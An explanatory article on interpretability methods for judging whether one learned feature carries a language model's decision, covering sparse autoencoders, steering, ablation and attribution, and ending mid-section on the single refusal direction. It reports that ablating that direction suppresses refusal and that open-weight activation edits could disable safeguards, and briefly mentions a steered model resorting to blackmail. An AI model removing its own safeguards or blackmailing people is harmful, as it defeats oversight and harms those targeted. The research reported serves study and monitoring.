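# When a Few Learned Features Carry High-Stakes AI Decisions

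## What does it mean for one feature to carry a decision?

In an experiment from *Circuits Updates* (2025), suppressing a single learned feature in Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku raised the model's accuracy from 48.1% to 93% on two-choice questions that each followed a statement of harmful intent. A feature is a pattern in a model's internal numbers that researchers can match to a concept and then turn up or down. In some experiments in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network between input and output, one feature determines whether a model refuses or answers. In others, the decision depends on many features, and removing any one of them changes little. A decision's concentration is the degree to which a few features account for it.

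### Activations and the residual stream

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, the model holds a long list of numbers, which it revises in a series of layers. Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, so the list for "it" can include information about the noun "it" refers to. The other part, a multi-layer perceptron, works on each token separately. Each part computes a result from the current list and adds it to the list. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. The list for one token at one layer is an activation, written *h* below. It is a vector, a point in a space that usually has thousands of dimensions.

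After the last layer, the model turns the final activation into a score, or logit, for every token it could produce next. If the choice is between two answers, such as "positive" and "negative", the decision is the sign of the logit difference, which is the score for "positive" minus the score for "negative". Later layers receive the output of earlier layers only through the residual stream, so an edit to the stream can affect everything computed after it.

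### Concepts as directions

A single neuron is usually a bad place to look for a concept. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that neurons are typically polysemantic, meaning that one neuron takes part in many functions with no evident connection. Researchers therefore look for directions. A direction is a unit vector *v* in activation space. The component of an activation *h* along it, the dot product *h·v*, measures how strongly the activation represents the direction's concept.

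The idea behind this is the linear representation hypothesis. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write it as a weighted sum:

*h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ*

Each *z* is the degree to which the text has some property (it is a question, it is about dogs, its tone is positive), and each *a* is the vector the model uses for that property. One reason to believe the hypothesis is that simple linear classifiers, called probes, can read many properties off activations, and pushing activations along a direction often changes the output as expected. Another reason, which Garg and colleagues take from earlier work on small networks, is that a neuron in the next layer starts by computing a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a linearly stored property in one step. The hypothesis has exceptions. Days, months and years appear to lie on circles,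 which need two dimensions each, although the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that the interpretation of those circles is still disputed.

A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* mutually perpendicular directions, and language surely involves more concepts than that. Models can represent more concepts by letting directions overlap a little, which is known as superposition. This overlap causes interference, because a readout for one concept also picks up part of any overlapping concept in the same text. Sparsity limits the interference. If at most *k* concepts are present at once and every pair of directions overlaps by less than *ε/k*, the interference on any one readout stays below *ε*. Garg and colleagues prove that a number of dimensions proportional to *k²* log *m* is enough to store *m* concepts this way, so for a fixed *k*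 the number of concepts can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Shi and colleagues give an example that can be checked by hand, in which three concepts are represented by directions in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. If one concept is present at strength 1, its own readout is 1 and the other two are −½, so setting negative values to zero recovers the correct strengths exactly. If all three are present equally, the vectors cancel, and no readout can distinguish that text from one with none of the concepts. Overlap also complicates any claim about a single feature, because removing one direction from an activation also removes part of its neighbors.

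### Sparse autoencoders and what they leave out

To use any of this, researchers need to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that they train on a model's activations to look for directions nobody has named in advance. Its encoder computes a strength for every entry in a large dictionary and sets nearly all of them to zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation from the entries that remain:

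*z = σ(Uh + b)*

*ĥ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ*

Here *U* and *b* are learned weights, *σ* is the rule that zeroes weak values, *dᵢ* is the unit direction of entry *i*, and *c* is a constant offset. Training pulls the reconstruction *ĥ* toward *h* while a penalty or a fixed budget keeps the number of nonzero strengths small. A feature is one entry in the dictionary, with its direction and its strength *zᵢ*; some papers call it a "latent" instead. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, allowed 64 active features per activation. Shi and colleagues list a dictionary of 16 million entries for GPT-4 and one of 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, about 12 million of which ever become active. Researchers chose these sizes, and they are not counts of the concepts in the model.

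After a feature is learned, a person or another language model reads the passages where it is strongest and labels it with a short description, such as "refusal" or "French text". These labels deserve some caution. In one comparison that Shi and colleagues cite, a dictionary whose directions were frozen at random values scored 0.87 on an automated test of how well such descriptions predict a feature's activity, while a trained dictionary scored 0.90.

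The reconstruction is never perfect. The part it misses, *e = h − ĥ*, is called "dark matter", and any analysis that credits a decision to features doesn't explain the part of the decision that runs through *e*. That part can matter a great deal. Shi and colleagues describe a study of subject-verb agreement in the small model Pythia-70M in which removing the error terms from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. In the same study, about 100 features accounted for most of the model's behavior, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. How concentrated a decision looks therefore depends on whether one counts features or neurons.

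Researchers usually report the quality of an SAE as the share of activation variance it explains, which can be very misleading. In many models, a few abnormally large activation values put most of the variance along one direction. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance, but when they excluded that direction, the SAEs left 33% of the remaining variance unexplained. An SAE can also explain much of the variance without finding the right directions. In a toy setting with 3,200 known features, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an SAE that explained about two thirds of the variance but recovered only three of the features.

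A more serious problem for claims about single features is that the features that looked most important in GPT-2 were the least likely to reappear when the SAE was trained a second time. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's predictions worsened without them. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart in a second training run, compared with about 27 of 50 features drawn at random. The dominant direction is again the cause, because each run represents it with a different set of features. When Delisle and Tan removed that direction before training, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 recurred in the affected models. Even so, a claim that one SAE feature carries a decision is partly a claim about a particular dictionary until someone repeats the finding with another.

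### Directions from two sets of examples

The older and simpler method starts from a concept that the researcher has already chosen. For sentiment, one collects activations on positive texts and on negative texts, averages each set, and subtracts:

*v = mean(h on positive texts) − mean(h on negative texts)*

Scaling the result to length one gives the difference-in-means direction. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) computed this direction in GPT-2 and compared it with directions from four other methods. Its cosine similarity was 99.1% with the direction of a trained probe and 83.1% to 94.6% with the other three, so the choice of method made only a modest difference.

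The subtraction keeps every average difference between the two sets, including unwanted ones. If the positive reviews happen to be more formal, some formality ends up in *v*. Careful pairing reduces this problem. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) gives a version that subtracts within matched pairs of examples, so whatever the two members share cancels out. An SAE needs no labels and tends to make finer distinctions, sometimes splitting one concept over several features. "A single direction" is therefore a weaker finding than "a single feature". The sum of forty feature directions is also one direction, and an experiment that removes it will not show whether one of those features or all forty produced the effect.

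### Steering and ablation

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations as the model runs:

*h′ = h + αv*

A positive *α* pushes toward positive sentiment, and a negative one pushes away from it. A large enough push in any direction makes the output incoherent. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, kept their pushes between 1% and 5% of the activation's length. Tigges and colleagues subtracted larger and larger multiples of the sentiment direction while a model continued an enthusiastic film review. The continuations became steadily more negative but stayed coherent.

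Ablation takes the component along the direction out:

*h′ = h − (h·v)v*

If the component is normally far from zero, setting it to zero gives the rest of the network an unusual input. Mean ablation avoids this by setting the component to its average *m*, so that *h′ = h − (h·v − m)v*.

Suppose an activation is *h* = (3, 4) and the sentiment direction is (1, 0). Ablation removes the sentiment component, giving (0, 4). Steering with *α* = −6 reverses the sentiment at the same strength, giving (−3, 4). The experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku used negative steering, so on its own it does not show what ablation would have done.

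Ablating an SAE feature *j* sets *zⱼ* to zero, which subtracts *zⱼdⱼ* from the reconstruction. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* that the difference between the ablated output and the original model's output includes the effect of reconstruction error as well as the feature's effect. They therefore compare two runs on reconstructed activations, one with the feature and one without.

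### Detecting, removing and adding

Saying that a feature "carries" a decision can mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest sense is detection, in which the feature's strength tracks some property of the text. A model does not necessarily rely on information that a probe can easily read from its activations. Khan and colleagues reduced each tweet to eight numbers, its components along eight emotion directions, and probes trained on those numbers identified its sentiment with 88.66% accuracy in one Qwen2.5 model and 90.70% in a larger one. Removing the emotion components from the activations lowered the two models' accuracy by only 2.39 and 1.10 percentage points more than removing random components did. The edits were matched in size to keep the comparison fair, which can mean removing only part of the emotion component, so complete removal could reduce accuracy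 further.

SAE features show the same gap. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats the encoder as the half of an SAE that detects and the decoder as the half that generates, and a feature that detects a concept well need not steer the model well. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), the coefficients used to select features were typically 130 to 400 times larger than the effect of steering those features, and they had the opposite sign in 21% to 50% of cases.

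A feature is necessary if removing it changes the output. It is pivotal, the strictest form of necessity, if removing it alone reverses the decision. Necessity can also be partial. When Tigges and colleagues ablated the sentiment direction, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy on film reviews. Ablating it only at the commas removed 36%, because the model gathers the sentiment of a clause at its punctuation.

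Necessity tests can mislead in both directions. If a model holds the same information in two places, removing one copy may do nothing even though the model normally uses it. Removal may also do damage that has little to do with the concept. Delisle and Tan found that much of the harm from ablating their top-ranked features came from upsetting a balance in which the features' errors had canceled one another. The usual control is to remove random directions of the same size. In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) removed a sentiment direction from three models, and the accuracy of a separate classifier trained on their intact activations fell by 5.5, 15.8 and 37.2 percentage points. Removing random directions lowered it by at most 0.88 points. The larger drops show that the information had left the activations, but they are only indirect evidence that the models would have answered differently.

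Sufficiency is the claim that adding the feature produces the output. Tigges and colleagues tested something close to this. At a single layer, they took the component along a direction from one review and wrote it into the activations for a review of the opposite sentiment. With the difference-in-means direction, this flipped the model's verdict in 81.8% of cases on simple template sentences but only 17.4% on real film reviews. A direction optimized for the purpose flipped the verdict in 53.5% of cases on the real reviews. In a stricter sense, the named directions are sufficient if the model can still do the task when researchers rebuild the activation from those directions alone and discard the rest.

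Removing a feature and adding it can have different effects. Radwan's largest drop from removing a direction was in a Qwen model, but steering with the same kind of direction had no measurable effect on the sentiment of text from Qwen or Gemma models. It worked moderately well in Llama and Mistral. A feature's effect can also change with context. Hoang and colleagues ablated the same features across many prompts in Gemma-2-2B and found that few of them consistently shifted the output in the same direction.

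### High-stakes decisions

Film reviews are a convenient test because misjudging one does little harm. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) calls an interaction high-stakes when the context indicates that a model's outputs or actions "could lead to substantial real-world consequences", and gives medical and investment advice as examples. Applied to decisions, this definition covers a model's choice to refuse or assist with a dangerous request, and its judgments about how urgently a patient needs care or whether a job applicant deserves an interview. It also covers harmful acts by an agent, a model that can send messages or run code without a person approving each step. A refusal or yes-or-no judgment often depends on a logit difference at one token, but an agent acts over thousands of tokens, which makes it harder to identify where the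 decision happened and what carried it.

If one feature does carry such a decision, the model has a single point of failure, but also a single place to monitor. Anyone who can edit the activations, which includes anyone running a model with public weights, could switch off a safeguard by removing one component. A cleverly worded prompt or careless further training might also weaken that component. On the other hand, the model already computes its activations, so a monitor could read one number with almost no extra computation and raise an alarm before the output appears. Switching off the safeguard requires that the feature be necessary, while monitoring requires both reliable detection and the absence of any other route to the same decision.

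## How is a feature's share of a decision measured?

The most direct way to measure how much a decision depends on a feature is to remove the feature and run the model again. An invented example keeps the arithmetic simple. Suppose a language model reads loan applications and answers "approve" or "deny", and five features at one layer bear on the answer. The logit difference, here the score for "approve" minus the score for "deny", is a sum:

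*logit difference = b + c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄ + c₅*

Each *c* is a feature's contribution, the amount the logit difference falls when a researcher removes that feature alone. The bias *b* covers everything else, including whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. For one applicant, the contributions are +4.0, +0.6, +0.5, −0.4 and +0.3, and the bias is −2.0, so the logit difference is 3.0 and the model approves the loan.

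### Removing features

Without the first feature, the logit difference is −1.0 and the model denies the loan, so that feature is pivotal. Without any one of the other four, the logit difference stays between 2.4 and 3.4.

Now suppose the bias is +2.0, perhaps because the rest of the application is strong. The logit difference starts at 7.0, and removing the first feature lowers it to 3.0. The feature still contributes 4.0, as before, but the model approves even without it. Whether a feature is pivotal depends on how close the decision was without it. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of an image classifier, none of eight selected features changed a prediction when the researchers suppressed it, even when they did so across the whole image.

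Testing features one at a time also misses groups that reverse a decision only when removed together. Suppose a different SAE represents the first feature as four features that contribute +1.0 each. Removing any one of them leaves a logit difference of 2.0, so none is pivotal, although removing all four gives −1.0 as before. Researchers therefore rank the features and remove the top *k* together for increasing values of *k*. In the original loan example, the decision reverses at *k* = 1. After the split, the logit difference falls to 2.0, 1.0, 0.0 and then −1.0, so the decision reverses at *k* = 4. The effect may not grow steadily with *k*, because some of the removed features may have opposed the decision.

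Removing *k* random features gives a baseline. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies this test to a probe that recognizes actions in videos. Removing the 50 features with the largest probe weights lowered its accuracy from 19.1% to 16.3%, while removing 50 random features gave 19.2%. With an SAE trained to keep its features steady from frame to frame, removing the top 500 cut accuracy from 19.3% to 8.5%, the largest lasting drop of any variant. The SAE's training can therefore account for some of the concentration seen in this test.

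### Share and effective number

A feature's share is the size of its contribution divided by the total size of all contributions:

*sᵢ = |cᵢ| / (|c₁| + |c₂| + … + |cₙ|)*

In the loan example the denominator is 5.8, and the first feature's share is 4.0/5.8, or 69%. The absolute values keep shares between 0% and 100%. Dividing by the logit difference instead would give the first feature a share of 133%, because the bias and the fourth feature cancel part of its contribution.

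The effective number of features condenses all the shares into one figure:

*N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)*

*N* is *n* if *n* features contribute equally, and 1 if one feature makes the whole contribution. The squared shares in the loan example add up to 0.50, so *N* is about 2.0. Statisticians use the same formula, called the participation ratio, to estimate how many dimensions a cloud of data points fills. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) traces it to work from 1970. Hoang and colleagues point out that an alternative based on entropy gives more weight to small contributions. It yields 2.8 for the same five features. Effective numbers from different studies are comparable only if the studies use the same formula.

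| Version of the example | Logit difference | Top share | Effective number | After removing the top feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias −2.0 | 3.0 | 69% | 2.0 | −1.0 (denied) |
| Bias +2.0 | 7.0 | 69% | 2.0 | 3.0 (approved) |
| Bias −2.0, top feature split into four | 3.0 | 17% | 6.9 | 2.0 (approved) |

The first two versions have the same concentration but differ in whether a feature is pivotal. The first and third could describe the same model with different SAEs. A share is therefore hard to interpret without the logit difference before and after removing the feature and some description of the SAE's dictionary.

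A feature's measured share also depends on how the feature is removed. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested four language models on judging whether statements were true or false. They intervened on individual neurons rather than SAE features, and placed each intervention on a scale where +1 is the neuron's normal signal, 0 is the midpoint between its values for a true and a false statement, and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. Setting a neuron to zero or to its average puts it at a point on this scale that varies from prompt to prompt.

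Moving one neuron in a Llama model, or two in each of the other models, from +1 to −1 removed 53% to 57% of the margin between right and wrong answers. That is a large share for one or two neurons among hundreds of thousands. But if the effect is proportional to the signal, as the study's other measurements suggest, neutralizing the neurons would remove only about half as much. Even after the full swap, the average margin still favored the right answer, so these neurons were not pivotal on the typical prompt.

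Calculating shares also assumes that contributions add up. They do if the rest of the model is affine, meaning that it only multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants, but real models are not affine. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) tested how much this matters in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active SAE features, removed hundreds of random subsets, and predicted the results by adding up the features' individual effects. The typical prediction left some variation unexplained in all 57 combinations of model, layer and task, though often very little. On subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the sum left about 2% of the variation unexplained, compared with 12% when they replaced the SAE's features with other axes through the same space.

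Summing individual effects works less well for steering. On a set of difficult exam questions, the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of steering combinations was 0.59 when Ma and colleagues modeled only individual effects and 0.78 when they also modeled pairs. A share is therefore a better guide to the effect of removing features than to the effect of adding them.

### Attribution

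Exact ablation takes one model run per feature, which is too slow for the two-million-feature SAEs that OpenAI typically uses. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) use a gradient to estimate every feature's effect at once.

Let *L* be the model's log-loss on a completion *C*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to *C*. Let *a* be the activation at one token, *d* a feature's direction, and *ā* the average activation over many prompts. In this notation, mean ablation gives the edited activation

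*a′ = a − ((a − ā)·d) d*

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point by a straight line. With *g* for the gradient of *L* with respect to the activation, it gives

*L(a′) ≈ L(a) + g·(a′ − a)*

Substituting the first equation into the second gives the estimated change in loss, which is the feature's attribution:

*δ = −(g·d) ((a − ā)·d)*

The first factor measures how steeply the loss changes along the feature's direction, and the second measures how far the feature is from its average. If *δ* is positive, removing the feature would raise the loss and make the completion less likely, so the feature supported the completion. A feature at its average has an attribution of zero, even if the gradient is steep. The gradient alone, by contrast, picks out features that could have produced the completion, whether or not they were active. Computing *a* and *g* takes one forward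 pass and one backward pass, and each feature then requires only two dot products.

For a choice between two completions, Dupre la Tour and Mossing subtract one completion's attribution from the other's. When each completion is a single token, the difference between the two losses is exactly minus the logit difference, so the difference in attributions estimates the contribution *c* from the loan example. They average this difference over tokens and many pairs of completions, then use the average to shortlist features for steering tests on models with harmful or overly agreeable behavior. As a simplification, the formula uses the activation's component along *d* instead of the strength that the SAE's encoder assigns, so a feature gets some credit for other features whose directions overlap with its own.

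The approximation fails when the gradient changes between the actual activation and the average. Dupre la Tour and Mossing give the example of a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends. Suppose a feature's component *x* adds 10·sigmoid(*x*) to the logit difference, and *x* is 6 now and 0 on average. Replacing 6 with 0 lowers the logit difference by about 5.0, but the curve is almost flat at *x* = 6, so the straight-line estimate is only 0.15. A feature can thus appear irrelevant because its effect on the answer is so strong that the model is no longer sensitive to small changes in it. Using integrated gradients reduces the problem by averaging the gradient at several points between the two values, but requires more runs.

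The next term of the Taylor expansion shows how fast the error grows. If *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss and *x* = (*a − ā*)*·d* is the amount removed, the largest part of the error is usually

*½ x² (d·Hd)*

The estimate grows in proportion to *x*, and this error grows with the square of *x*, so attribution is least reliable for the very active features that matter most in a study of concentration. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured the errors for the five most important components in 14 combinations of model and task. Most of these components were attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. The average errors ran from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. One head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its true effect and 27th by attribution.

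Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to the network's response after the component, not the component itself. They therefore compute the curvature term through the whole network, which takes one more backward pass. This cut the error from 7.4% to 0.6% on one Gemma task, but on a Pythia task with unusually large edits the correction overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%. The ratio of the curvature term to the estimate can also flag unreliable estimates. In Pythia-410M, a threshold on this ratio caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, although nearly two thirds of its flags were false alarms.

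Earlier studies found similar problems. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports that attribution explained only 27% of the variance in true effects and overstated them about twofold. *AtP* (2024) describes large effects that attribution missed because attention had saturated, a form of the sigmoid problem. Attribution is best used to choose which features to ablate, and their shares should then be measured by ablation.

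### Why one direction always decides at the last layer

After the last layer, the model rescales the final activation *h* and takes its dot product with one fixed vector per token. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) writes out the result for two candidate answers, which simplifies to

*logit difference = (w·h) / ρ*

Here *w* is the difference between the two answers' vectors, multiplied by the learned weights of the rescaling step, and *ρ* is a positive number that depends on the size of *h*. Because *ρ* is positive, only the sign of *w·h* determines the answer. Ablating the component of *h* along *w* makes the logit difference exactly zero, and reversing that component reverses the decision.

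This is true of every choice between two tokens, whether the choice depends on one feature or ten thousand. We therefore learn nothing about how the model evaluated the application by finding a single direction that controls approval at the last layer. Such a direction follows from how a transformer turns activations into words. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) treats the same fact as a convenience, because it lets researchers split a logit difference among the components that wrote to the residual stream.

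Such a split can show that many components write to the one direction. In a Qwen model, *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* attributes half of the direct effect on the answer to 14 attention heads and 80% to 46 heads. The paper also shows that counting at the last layer attributes the effect to whichever component wrote the answer last. The heads that fetched the answer from the prompt accounted directly for 0.36 of a swing of 1.33, while a band of later layers that passed their result on accounted for 1.12.

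Earlier in the network, nearly the same is true for each prompt separately, since the gradient of the logit difference is always one direction. But that direction can change from prompt to prompt, because the later layers respond differently to different contexts. A fixed direction at a middle layer that controls the decision across many prompts is therefore a real finding about the model, because the later layers must be using it in much the same way each time.

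A direction in a model's later layers can also appear to represent a judgment when it represents only an answer letter. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built steering directions from multiple-choice questions in which A meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". Steering four models about three quarters of the way through their layers moved answers toward the intended judgment by 4.63 on a log-probability scale. When the researchers reassigned the letters, the same directions under one new assignment still moved answers toward the old letters by 3.00, but away from the intended judgment by 0.33.

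The part of each direction that lay in the few dimensions controlling the choice of letter held 15.4% of the direction's squared length but kept 96.3% of this effect. The effect is therefore highly concentrated, but it is mostly an effect on the choice of letter. On another dataset, where the researchers steered at middle layers, the directions followed the judgment more than the letter. Because both the data and the layers differed, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of depth.

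### Random directions as a control

Random directions of the same size as a learned direction make a useful control because they barely overlap with it. In a space of *d* dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√*d*, which is 0.02 for 2,500 dimensions. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) found about this much overlap in Qwen3-4B between random directions and a learned direction for declining to answer. The random directions did not clearly change how often the model declined.

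This control is informative only at layers where the model still has substantial computation to do. At the last layer, a random direction is almost perpendicular to *w*, so removing it barely changes the answer, and removing *w* will always have a larger effect.

Random directions can also affect a model's output. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one random direction changed the rate of a type of story event by about 7 and 8 percentage points at two high strengths. At the lower of those strengths, the intended direction moved the rate 24 points up or 18 points down relative to the random one. *Many Are My Names* (2026) tested 50 random directions at each of three layers for steady effects on a model's writing, and 40% to 72% passed. A human reader could name a distinct effect for most of the real features, but for only a minority of the random directions that passed. A study has a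 weak control if it reports only one random direction or only counts how many features "have an effect".

Better controls match the learned direction in more than size. Besides random directions of the same size, *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tests directions built from the same examples with shuffled labels, and random directions that disrupt unrelated outputs as much as the learned one does. The learned directions had an average effect of 0.124, while all three kinds of control had effects near zero. This shows that the particular direction matters, but another direction might work just as well.

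A direction can pass such controls and still mislead if a researcher has optimized it for its effect. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) gives a toy example, which *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) repeats. A network stores an input *x* as (*x*, 0, *x*) and computes its output as twice the second number plus the third. The output is *x* and comes entirely from the third number, because the first is unused and the second is always zero. Yet removing the direction (1, 1, 0) changes the activation to (*x*/2, −*x*/2, *x*), and the output becomes zero. This happens because the edit transfers variation from the unused first number to the second, which affects the output but normally doesn't vary.

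*Whose Effect Is It?* cites a case in a real model where patching one direction inside a layer lowered the logit difference by 46.7%, but patching the whole layer changed it by only 8%. A larger effect from patching a direction than from patching the layer that contains it is a sign of this illusion.

### How the dictionary changes the result

The loan example counted the SAE's reconstruction error as part of the bias, so no share includes it. The top share could therefore be the same for a dictionary that misses half of the relevant information as for one that misses none. Often, the most information is lost in going from the full SAE to the features that researchers can name. In *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), the SAE explained 99.7% of the variance in an activation, but the 15 features the researchers had interpreted explained 30.7%.

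Editing a feature can also change the reconstruction error. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied SAEs that keep only the *k* strongest features at each token. In 74% to 89% of cases, zeroing one feature changed which features the next layer's SAE kept, because many features were just below the cutoff. These switches made the SAE's version of the change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the model's actual change, and a shift in the reconstruction error canceled the excess. Much of what looked like a chain of features switching on and off was an artifact of the cutoff. Using more accurate predictions of these switches made Li's forecasts of the model's output worse.

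Feature splitting, as in the loan example, lowers the top share and raises the effective number without any change in the model. It depends partly on the size of the dictionary, since a larger one has room for finer distinctions, and partly on the type of SAE. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) looked for redundant pairs of features in more than 600 SAEs. In the standard type, 71% of the top 100 features belonged to at least one such pair, compared with under 4% in Matryoshka SAEs, which learn a small dictionary nested inside larger ones.

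One remedy is to add up the contributions of related features before computing shares, which would bring the four-way split in the loan example back to 69%. But researchers have to decide which features are related, and a broad enough grouping will make any decision look concentrated, so they should settle on the groups before measuring their effects.

The type of SAE can determine whether a feature seems necessary. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, removed features that respond to only one word. This lowered the model's score for that word in 178 of 208 combinations of layer and SAE. With one family of SAEs, however, the word returned to within a factor of two of its original rank 96% to 98% of the time. Cho and colleagues ruled out the activation function as the explanation and suspect the recipe used to train those SAEs.

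### Differences between training runs

Two SAEs trained the same way on the same data can learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed that sets the starting weights. In an SAE with 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features recurred across seeds.

The unshared features may matter less than that number suggests. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. Most features recurred in nearly every run, while a smaller group recurred in almost none. Masking these unstable features harmed the model's predictions much less than masking stable ones, even when four times as many were masked because they were active less often. Gerasimov and colleagues drew random samples from both groups, whereas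 Delisle and Tan looked at the top 50 features and found that the most important features in GPT-2 were the least likely to recur. Both findings could be right, because a dictionary can be stable on average and still unstable among the few features that a claim of concentration depends on.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features from different runs occupied largely the same region of activation space. Each run seems to divide that region along different axes. A feature's share can therefore change from seed to seed while the region's total contribution stays about the same.

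Features matched by direction may not have the same effect. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, paired features from different training runs on two image models, removed each member of a pair separately, and compared the changes in the output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. Depending on the model and layer, 12% to 70% of pairs passed, while none passed when Li shuffled the matches. Features that point the same way can still respond to different parts of an image, so repeating a finding with a second SAE requires repeating the ablation.

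### Compensation by later layers

Ablation can understate a feature's role if later layers make up for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes attention layers that partly compensated when researchers removed another one, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such compensation in several models, though it was incomplete and noisy. Suppose later layers add 2.5 back to the logit difference when the first loan feature is removed. The difference is then 1.5 instead of −1.0, so the feature seems to contribute 1.5 and no longer seems pivotal.

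The best-studied case is GPT-2's completion of "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads help to write "Mary", and the margin of "Mary" over "John" is 2.57. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the main and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

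Gong and colleagues prove that no score based on one component at a time in the intact model can always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. They therefore remove the main components first, then measure how much each remaining component's effect grows. This method scored 0.94 at identifying the known backups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that leaves the main components in place scored 0.67.

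Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea that backups lie dormant. In their true-or-false experiments, many later neurons already worked against the verdict in the intact model, and did so more strongly when the main neurons' signal was stronger. When the researchers weakened that signal, the opposition weakened too, which looks like compensation. Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 responded in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those opposed it. The same rule fitted seven of the ten heads they could test in the GPT-2 example. The disagreement affects how researchers should search for compensation, because they can detect this opposition before removing anything.

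### Labels and effects

A feature's label usually describes the text that activates it, while its share of a decision depends on what later layers do with it. Wang, Hu and colleagues tested how closely the two are related (*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, 2025). They trained 90 SAEs on three language models and scored each on how well short descriptions predicted when its features were active and on how well its features steered the model. The rank correlation between the scores was 0.298. The more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering in roughly 65% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. When Wang and colleagues kept only the features that most changed the model's next-word predictions, steering improved by about half, and the correlation with interpretability disappeared.

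Features with similar labels can also have different effects, and it may be impossible to tell from the labels which one will matter for a given question. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, asked a model from Anthropic for the color of grass. Two active features could both fairly be labeled "green", since they responded to green-related text and favored words for green. Inhibiting the first changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the second had no effect. The second feature fed into later features for hexadecimal color codes, the numbers that specify colors on web pages. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, inhibiting this feature changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

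Goel and colleagues then assembled ten groups of three to five similar features, only one of which steered the model on a given prompt, and asked another model, Opus 4.7, to identify it. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, Opus scored 0.457 when it saw the text that activated each feature. Its score improved to 0.355 when it also saw the words each feature favored and the later features each one fed into. These tests are small and preliminary, but similar features also differed in their effects in a more serious setting. Of several features related to desperation, only one made the model Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail when the researchers strengthened it, and its connections led to features for acting on desperation rather than discussing it.

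## Does refusal depend on a single direction?

The best-known claim that a single direction carries a safety decision comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers computed a difference-in-means direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, then tested its causal effect on refusal. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 new harmful instructions, and removing the direction suppressed those refusals. Adding it made the models refuse when given 100 harmless instructions that they normally answered. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

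By these tests, the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal, and the result held across models of widely varying sizes and two styles of safety training. The experiments did not test whether other directions would also pass, so they don't show that this direction is the only one. They also don't establish what the direction represents. Because the models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and answered the harmless ones, the subtraction mixes the representation of harm with that of refusal. Chat models also decline many requests for reasons unrelated to harm, such as a missing attachment.

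### Concept cones

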